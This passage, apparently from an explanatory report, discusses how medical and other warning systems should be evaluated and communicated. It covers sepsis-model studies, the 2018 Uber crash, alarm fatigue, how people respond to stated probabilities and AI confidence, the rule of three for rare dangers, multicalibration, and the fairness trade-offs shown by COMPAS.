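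A 2026 meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for its sepsis model. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replies that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has since done well at four health systems. This is a fair defence of the new model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

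### Counting patients or counting predictions

All the AUCs above for the new version treat a hospital stay as one case. But the model produces a score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to each alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the same scores per stay and per prediction. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, where the new version ran silently and without local retraining.

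| | Per hospital stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The same alerts can produce such different figures depending on whether they are counted by patient or by prediction. In a hypothetical ward, ten patients each score above the threshold at 20 hourly checks, and two of them develop sepsis. Counted by patient, two of the ten warnings are right, or 20%. Counted by prediction, an alert might be right only if sepsis begins within the next eight hours. If four of each septic patient's 20 alerts do meet that condition, 8 of the 200 alerts are right, or 4%, and a nurse who answered every alert would find 24 false ones for each true one.

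Counting by stay also treats septic and non-septic patients differently. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This discards the false alerts that septic patients had earlier in their stay. It also makes the result depend on how long people stay, because a longer stay includes more scores that could be high by chance. If random variation pushes 1% of hourly scores over the threshold, independently each time, a 5-hour visit has a 5% chance of at least one false alert and a 7-day stay has an 82% chance.

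In Boston, non-septic patients had a median stay of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alerts and made the model look better. Differences in observation time can also make a model look worse. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Judging each patient by their highest score gave about the same AUC as judging every hourly score (0.67). The AUC for the highest score rose when the researchers observed non-septic patients for about as long as septic ones. A single prediction six hours before onset gave a lower AUC, 0.61.

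Some studies that counted by prediction found better results than those in Boston. For sepsis within 12 hours, Wong and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours. Their hospitals had retrained the model, which may explain part of the difference. The calculation probably explains another part, because Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. This compares patients only with others who have been in hospital equally long, so scoring people higher soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, doesn't raise the AUC.

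False alerts were common in all of these studies. Even with retraining, the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The range fell to between 4 and 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. The lower range is more useful to a hospital that adds flagged patients to a watch list for the rest of their stay, and the higher range to one that interrupts a nurse and expects treatment to begin.

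Many hospitals mute repeated alerts, which reduces interruptions but can hide an important alert. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at 6 a.m., a nurse finds nothing wrong, and the system mutes further alerts for eight hours. If sepsis begins at 3 p.m., the first alert came too early, and the system could not send another until 2 p.m. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

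### Do the alerts help patients?

A model can predict sepsis well without changing patients' treatment or survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review of alerts in emergency care, found that only 3 of 11 studies had measured the effects of alerts on either. The evidence that fewer patients die when hospitals use COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can abstain, comes only from before-and-after comparisons.

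The best-known evidence of benefit comes from TREWS, a sepsis alert system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. Clinicians review each alert and can confirm it. Among septic patients whom TREWS had flagged, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports this as a relative reduction of 18.7%. Together, the figures imply that about 14% of patients died after a prompt confirmation and about 18% otherwise.

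The researchers describe this as an association, because nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation at random. An alert may go unanswered for hours because the care team is overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team's patients may do worse with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for as many such differences as they could. But the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS, so it can't show how many lives the system saved.

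A randomised trial in Thailand gives stronger evidence for a smaller effect. With a machine learning alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. After three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points.

An alert for children had similar results. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares almost 600,000 visits to two emergency departments before and after the alert was introduced. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported, but the mean time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and patients received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Mortality among septic children fell from 6.1% to 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of visits in which staff diagnosed sepsis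 also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the additional cases were milder, mortality would have fallen even without better treatment.

Most of the evidence on emergency triage more broadly is about prediction. In an October meta-analysis, Ashour (2026) pooled four studies of models that predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care. The average AUC was 0.874, and in four studies that directly compared the models with conventional triage, the models' AUCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Many of the prediction studies didn't report calibration properly or test the model at another hospital.

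Ashour also modelled 10,000 emergency visits, in which such systems would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but escalate 45 to 120 more patients who weren't critically ill. That is between about 1 and 10 unnecessary escalations for each additional patient caught, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. This would be worthwhile to anyone who considers a missed critical illness more than ten times as bad as an unnecessary escalation. But these numbers come from assumptions about thresholds and base rates, and nobody has observed them in an emergency department.

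### The Uber crash of 2018

A car has only seconds to act on a warning, and a false alarm can be dangerous if it makes the car brake hard in traffic. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the system had classified her.

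| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane beside the car |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
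| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Misclassification alone needn't have caused the crash, since a car should also avoid bicycles and unknown objects. The greater problem was that the system discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the system treated her as a new object with no known movement. It then treated her as stationary or, once it had kept the same label for a moment, as travelling along the next lane like ordinary traffic.

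The classifier abstained when it labeled something an "unknown object," but the system then treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Abstaining makes a car safer only if the car then allows for the dangerous possibilities, including that the object may be a person who keeps walking.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h). It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it didn't alert her. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. A sound warned her 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the pedestrian at 39 mph.

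Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little, because the system also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. The car needed to predict the woman's path several seconds earlier to avoid the collision. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

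Uber had also set Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes what Uber changed before it resumed testing in December 2018. The company removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's safety systems on and changed its software to retain an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. In this simulation, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the newer software also contained other changes, Uber's simulation doesn't show how much each one contributed.

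Uber also told the investigators that removing the delay hadn't led to more hard braking for false alarms. But the company was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, where the software had more time to check each hazard than in Tempe.

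## How do people respond to stated probabilities and alarms?

Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because the company feared false alarms. People who receive many false alarms often respond similarly by waiting, checking first or ignoring the alarm, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This can make even an accurate classifier useless, because its warnings prevent harm only if someone acts on them.

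### Why false alarms make responses rarer and slower

Signal detection theory describes how a person or a machine distinguishes signals from noise. Dangerous and harmless cases produce overlapping evidence, so a detector needs a criterion, the amount of evidence at which it acts. The best criterion depends on how common danger is and how bad missed dangers and false alarms would be.

A nurse who hears an alarm acts as a second detector. She starts from the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are right, and adds what she can see of the patient. Her own evidence has a likelihood ratio, which here compares real emergencies with false alarms. She should respond when

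likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (harm of a needless response / harm of ignoring a real emergency)

Suppose ignoring an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless response. Whether a clinician should respond to an alarm then depends on a ratio: how many times more likely her other observations of the patient are in an emergency than in a false alarm. If half of the alarms are right, the ratio must be at least 0.1, so she should respond unless the patient looks very well. If only one alarm in 25 is right, as in the Boston sepsis data when every prediction was counted, the ratio must be at least 2.4, so she needs some positive sign of danger before she responds, and looking for one takes time.

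*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises an experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

However, many people don't apply a strict criterion. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. Matching is inefficient if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one and the person has no other evidence. When 30% of alarms are right, ignoring all of them is correct more often than answering a random 30%.

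Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide differences in people's strategies. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while monitoring a simulated chemical plant. They lost as many points for missing a fault as for responding needlessly. By the second half, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were right, and nearly all alarms when 70% or 90% were right. But of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored almost every alarm, 16 answered some, and 3 answered almost all.

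The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished when another 80 students could check each alarm against reliable data. Each check took about eight seconds, but most students checked nearly all the alarms even when only 10% were right. They made the right decision after 98% of those alarms but had less time for arithmetic. In a third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task in a fourth experiment affected how students responded. A hospital can therefore reduce the harm from false alarms by making alarms easy to verify, as long as staff have time to check them.

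### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms that leads staff to respond late, inadequately or not at all. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, a study of alarm data, reports that fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms call for action. Many of the others are technically correct, such as an alarm for a fast pulse that needs no treatment.

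HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) describes a study that filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Almost all of the 11,745 alarms were technically valid, but only 50 were critical. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, but nurses reached the critical cases in about a minute on average. They evidently used more than the sound of the alarm to decide where to go. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, nurses said that they respond faster to alarms for seriously ill patients and put emergency patients first when short of staff.

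A single response can be dangerously late even if the average across 50 alarms is one minute. The nurses in Philadelphia also responded more slowly at the end of the working day.

Attempts to reduce alarm fatigue have had modest results. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses in intensive care rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses received a manual. More than half of the alarms still got an ineffective response, such as silencing the alarm without investigating its cause. In a pilot project, changing the default alarm settings and giving nurses standard training wasn't enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

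### False alarms and tornado warnings

About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents had little idea of that share and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

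*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares deaths and injuries across regions with different false alarm rates, using data from 1986 onwards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the researchers found significantly more casualties where false alarms were more common. The article also reports that a National Weather Service investigation of the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent.

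In surveys, people may misreport what they do in a storm. Comparisons between regions can mislead because regions with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast or houses that give less protection. Still, the surveys suggest that the public probably doesn't keep a careful count of false alarms, although students in a laboratory can. Hearing sirens every few weeks may affect people more than a statistic they never see.

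### Percentages, words and other formats

A percentage lets people apply their own threshold, and it isn't wrong just because the danger doesn't appear. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether percentages improve decisions. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied by round and averaged 50%. For half of the 240 students, protection cost 75 tokens, so they should have bought it only when the chance of a loss exceeded 75%. The table shows how often these students made the better choice.

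| Information in each round | When taking the risk was better | When buying protection was better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% |
| Recommendation only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Recommendations worked slightly better when they supported the players' usual choice, but probabilities worked much better when the players needed to depart from it. Earlier false alarms made players less willing to depart from their usual choice, especially if they had seen only recommendations. In a second study, explaining how the recommendations followed from the probabilities did not work as well as showing the probabilities.

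Frequencies such as "4 in 100" can make calculations easier. In a 1998 experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, doctors estimating the chance of disease after a positive test got 46% of the answers right when the information came as frequencies and 10% when it came as percentages. Doctors don't need to do this calculation if a classifier displays the final probability, but the format can still change what they decide. In a 2000 study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, clinicians were asked whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, compared with 21% when they read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. The frequency made clinicians more cautious, which is an improvement only if they would otherwise be too willing to discharge patients.

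Words are less precise than numbers. Bolton and Katok cite research showing that people interpret verbal probabilities very differently, and an experiment by Budescu and colleagues in which adding a numerical range made interpretations more consistent. If a hospital's threshold for intervening is a 5% risk, a nurse who takes "unlikely" to mean 15% will intervene where one who takes it to mean 3% will not. The recommendations in Bolton and Katok's game were also words without numbers, and players often ignored them when it mattered.

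Graded alarms use colours or different messages to show how likely danger is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them in 1988 on people who had to track a target while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The graded alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and use the likelihood information, without necessarily adding to their mental load.

Experiments with prediction sets have had mixed results. In a randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people labelled images and texts more accurately when they saw conformal sets than when they saw fixed-length lists with the same coverage, because they could tell from the length of a set how difficult the case was. Also in 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that sets were no better than a single best guess for easy images, and sometimes worse, but were somewhat better for unfamiliar ones, especially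 when the sets were small. The errors in these tasks were all about equally serious, so the results don't resolve the objection by Hullman and colleagues that a set doesn't show how likely each of its members is.

### Showing an AI's confidence

Showing people an AI's confidence can help them decide when to follow its advice, but they don't always use it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying confidence led people to rely on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while detailed explanations had little effect on reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with AI help, and the AI's confidence hardly predicted whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

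People who improve with an AI's help may still do worse than the AI alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, even though they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Some hospital results are more encouraging. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, describes an evaluation in which nurses with an AI triage tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care. The evaluation covered the whole tool, so it can't isolate the effect of displaying a probability.

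Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a person and an AI make a good decision together. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65. Players saw 21 of the cards, guessed, then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied how well those probabilities fitted the players' own impressions.

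In the worst-aligned group, the researchers skewed the visible cards towards the AI's number. If the AI gave 60% and the pile was redder than that, players saw too few red cards, so their impression misled them about when to go above or below the AI's estimate. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Recalibrating the AI separately for each level of player confidence also helped the worst-aligned group, but only by about 2 points. A hospital that wants to recalibrate its AI this way needs to record what its doctors thought before they saw the AI's score.

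Miscalibrated confidence does more harm. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence differed between them.

| Average confidence | Gain in accuracy from the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points |
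| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points |

People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. Most then recognised it, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, so their decisions didn't improve significantly. Recalibrating a miscalibrated score is therefore better than printing a disclaimer beside it.

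An overconfident classifier can also make its user overconfident. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in a joint decision moves towards the AI's, particularly when they accept its advice. A doctor who agrees with an overconfident classifier may see less reason to order another test.

### Should a system exaggerate danger?

Designers can overstate a risk to make people take it seriously, and this can work at first. A user who acts only on risks above 20% will act if a true risk of 10% is stated as 30%. In the city experiment, people adopted the overconfident AI's advice about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the calibrated AI's.

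The advantage fades if users can see how often the system is right. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's confidence to judge whether its answer was correct, and learned the truth after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI initially accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, and were as accurate as people with an AI that wasn't overconfident.

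Li and Steyvers model this learning with the formula

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

where c is the stated confidence and v is the probability that the user actually believes. This has the same form as Platt scaling, with the user adjusting b and w after each error. If a system multiplies all odds by four, a stated 50% really means 20%, and an experienced user learns to read it that way. The exaggeration then gains nothing. When the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant a wrong answer, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

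Users of a real warning system may take much longer to learn. If a danger affects one case in 100, they see few real examples, and a hospital may not find out for days who was ill. An exaggerating system may therefore keep influencing users and causing unnecessary treatment for more than 50 cases. Users also can't correct for every kind of exaggeration. If a system reports every risk above 5% as 80%, a nurse may learn that most such alerts are false, but can't tell from the alert alone whether a patient's risk is 6% or 60%.

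People may also resist a more forceful warning from the start. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector. The more confident the verdict, the further people departed from it, especially if it accused someone of lying. The scale may explain part of this, since an extreme verdict leaves more room to move towards the middle. People probably resisted accusations more because calling someone a liar risks social consequences that a sepsis alert doesn't.

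LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared excessive warnings with unexaggerated probabilities. Students decided on 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised salting at one of four thresholds, and half of the students who got this advice also saw the probability of freezing. The table covers all students who got advice, except those LeClerc excluded for not taking the task seriously.

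| Threshold for advice to salt | Warnings that were false | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

At the 10% threshold, which produced excessive warnings, students who saw no probabilities did no better than a control group that got only a temperature forecast. Both groups' costs were $1,084. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% to avoid false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability at the 20% threshold saved $59 a night and made students more likely to follow the advice. The experiment was a good test of whether showing the probability helps, but it tested the cry-wolf effect only weakly because changing the threshold reduced the share of false warnings only from 68% to 53%.

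A system can thus lower its warning threshold as far as the harm from a missed case justifies without distorting the probabilities it reports. A sepsis alert might read "8% risk: check this patient", with a note that the hospital issues warnings from 5% because missing sepsis is much worse than an unnecessary check. Setting the threshold even lower to be safe would again produce too many warnings, and in LeClerc's experiment the printed probability offset only part of the resulting harm.

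This approach is less well tested for very small risks. The chance of freezing in LeClerc's experiment was never below 8%, and LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat probabilities near zero as no risk at all. Someone who reads "0.2% chance of a death cap" may eat the mushroom, even though that risk is twice the threshold for discarding it. A mushroom app should therefore put "don't eat this" first and show the actual estimate beside it.

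## What should be shown before a warning system is relied on?

A probability shown with a warning helps only if it is accurate, and a system that misses a danger gives neither a warning nor a probability. Buyers usually judge how accurate the probabilities are, and how well the system catches dangers, from a test on past cases. When danger is rare, even a perfect test result can be weak evidence because the test may include few dangerous cases.

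### The rule of three

Suppose a system warns about all n dangerous cases in a test. Its true miss rate m may still be above zero, because the test may not have included the kind of case it misses. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is

(1 − m)ⁿ

The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

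m ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that its miss rate is below 1%, a system must therefore be tested on about 300 dangerous cases without missing any. The exact number is 299, which is also the number needed to set a conformal threshold that keeps to a 1% limit with 95% probability. The table applies the exact formula to a danger that one hospital sees six times a year.

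| Dangerous cases, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.7 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 years |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 years |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of flagging all of 300 dangerous cases, so a developer should plan to test many more than 300.

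A hundred hospitals could collect 300 cases in six months by pooling their records, but the result would be an average, and the system might do worse at any one hospital. The cases must also be independent. If 300 photographs show only 30 different death caps, and the app tends to get all the pictures of a given mushroom right or all of them wrong, the plausible miss rate is closer to 9.5% than to 1%.

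Developers can test a warning system on dangerous cases from archives instead of waiting for new ones. However, archives contain only the dangers that somebody recognised, which are probably easier to detect. Developers also need ordinary cases in their natural proportions to measure false alarms and calibration.

The same arithmetic applies to rates per mile. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Evidence about very rare harms therefore has to come partly from simulations and from more frequent events, such as near misses, which are useful only as far as they predict the real harm.

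### Calibration within groups

A classifier can be calibrated for all patients together and wrong for the young and the old separately, as when a score of 0.2 covers real rates of 10% and 30%. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, in 2018. The developer lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and people with kidney disease. For every listed group and every score v, the classifier must satisfy

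share of dangerous cases among group members with score v ≈ v

To do this, a program searches for a group and a range of scores where the average score and the observed frequency differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It shifts those scores by the difference and searches again. In the example, it would lower the younger patients' score to 0.1 and raise the older patients' score to 0.3. Correcting one group can create a gap in another that overlaps with it, but the search must end because each shift lowers the mean Brier score by the share of cases shifted times the square of the difference, and the Brier score can't fall below zero. If the Brier score starts at 0.05 and every shift closes a gap of at least 0.1 for at least 1% of cases, there can be at most 500 shifts.

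Multicalibration is less useful when dangerous cases are rare. A group of 500 patients with a 1% base rate contains about five dangerous cases, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Multicalibration also gives no guarantee for groups that nobody specified in advance.

### Why error rates differ between groups

Even perfect calibration in every group doesn't make error rates equal between groups. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. In the table, a flag means a medium or high score.

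| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged defendants who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |
| False alarm rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica considered the program biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. Northpointe, its developer, replied that flagged defendants in both groups had nearly the same risk of reoffending. The figures support both statements.

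Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in the same year that such a conflict is unavoidable. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its dangerous cases and y the average score of its harmless ones. If the scores are calibrated within the group, their overall average equals the base rate:

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If two groups had the same x and the same y, the right-hand side would be the same for both, but the left-hand side differs whenever their base rates do. The only escape is a perfect classifier, with x = 1 and y = 0. Chouldechova derived a similar formula for yes-or-no warnings:

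false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and miss rate, their false alarm rates must differ, unless every warning is correct or the system misses every real case.

A hypothetical sepsis program gives every patient a risk of either 40% or 5% and warns at 40%. Both figures are correct in both age groups.

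| | 1,000 older patients | 1,000 younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 120 | 85 |
| Warnings | 200 | 100 |
| Warnings that are right | 80 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Miss rate | 40 of 120 (33%) | 45 of 85 (53%) |
| False alarm rate | 120 of 880 (14%) | 60 of 915 (7%) |

A calibrated system with more than two possible scores can have the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate in two groups at one particular threshold. At that threshold, its warnings are right more often in the group with the higher base rate.

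For warnings that trigger help, calibration is usually the better requirement. To bring the younger patients' miss rate down to 33%, the hospital would have to warn about some with a 5% risk. If it has set its threshold at 20% because needless treatment is harmful, those extra warnings would do more harm than good. The gap in miss rates still deserves attention, because another test that works well in younger patients might reduce it.

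Calibration gives less reason to rely on a warning system when the recorded outcomes are doubtful. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In medicine, a classifier trained on recorded diagnoses will understate the risk of any group whose illness doctors often overlook, and a calibration test on the same records will not reveal this. Angelopoulos uses his form of risk control to reduce bias in reoffending predictions across overlapping race and sex groups, but adjusting scores cannot correct errors in the records.

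### Testing a system where it will be used

Results from other hospitals only roughly predict how well a system will perform in a new one. In the four triage studies that Ashour pooled, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC in a new setting ran from 0.803 to 0.922. Ashour also calls for calibration checks in subgroups before routine use.

A hospital can get its own figures by running the system silently, as hospitals in Massachusetts did with Epic's updated sepsis model. This shows how well calibrated the scores are locally and how many alerts each shift would get. Statisticians often recommend at least 100 dangerous and 100 harmless cases for such a test, and 200 of each for a reliable calibration curve. If 3% of patients have sepsis, the test would need about 3,300 patients to include 100 with sepsis.

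Conditions can change while a warning system is in use. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's first sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the alerts were no longer useful. A study of 24 American hospitals found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in those weeks while the number of patients fell by 35%. Many of these patients were seriously ill with a virus, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, but it does show how quickly the workload can change.

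A simple monthly check is to add up all patients' predicted probabilities and compare the total with the number who fell ill. If the total is 40, chance alone typically moves the count by about 6 either way, so 55 cases would be good evidence that the scores have become too low. Changes in the rate of a rare danger take longer to detect. If a hospital expects one case a month and the base rate doubles, it will typically see six cases in the first three months instead of three, but chance would produce six or more about 8% of the time even if the rate had not changed. After a year, it will typically have seen 24 cases instead of 12, and chance would produce that many less than 1% of the time.

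The hospital can also monitor the inputs, such as patients' ages or missing laboratory results. This reveals a change in the inputs before any outcomes are known, but not whether the change has made the scores wrong.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Once staff act on warnings, outcomes no longer fairly test the probabilities. Suppose 100 patients have a correct risk of 30%, the hospital's warning threshold is 20%, and prompt treatment prevents half of the cases. Staff treat all 100, and 15 fall ill. In the monthly check, the system's estimate now appears to be twice the true risk. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 15%, the next 100 such patients trigger no warnings, and 30 fall ill.

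Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the success of medical models would make them look less accurate in this way. Conversely, if doctors stop treating patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients die and the prediction looks accurate.

Data from the silent run are free of these effects, but they become outdated. The most direct remedy is to withhold some warnings at random and see what happens. In the example, withholding 100 warnings would measure the risk to within about 9 percentage points, but it would allow about 15 illnesses that treatment would have prevented. Few ethics committees would accept that. Randomising only the patients whose risk is close to the threshold does far less harm, because the harms of warning and of not warning are nearly equal there. It checks the calibration only near the threshold, but errors there are the most likely to change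 a decision.

Hospitals can also introduce a system on different wards in random order. Every ward eventually gets it, and until then, comparing wards that have it with wards still waiting measures whether patients do better, which matters more than whether the scores stay calibrated. Another approach uses past records to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. It works only if the records contain every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, and a nurse's impression that someone looks unwell is often not recorded.

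The problem is smaller when the danger already exists at the time of the warning. A biopsy can show that a tumour was malignant, and a mycologist can identify a mushroom that the forager threw away. But people rarely check the cases that got no warning, so misses stay hidden. Checking a random sample of these cases would reveal misses slowly, because few of the cases are dangerous (only 1 in 940 in the earlier example of 10,000 screened cases). Checking a larger share of the cases just below the threshold finds misses with less work. Giving each of those cases less weight in the calculation keeps the extra checks from inflating the estimated miss rate.

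### What studies should report

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for medical prediction models. Its 27 items cover many of the weaknesses that make published results hard to use. Researchers should

- justify the number of cases
- explain how they chose any threshold
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups
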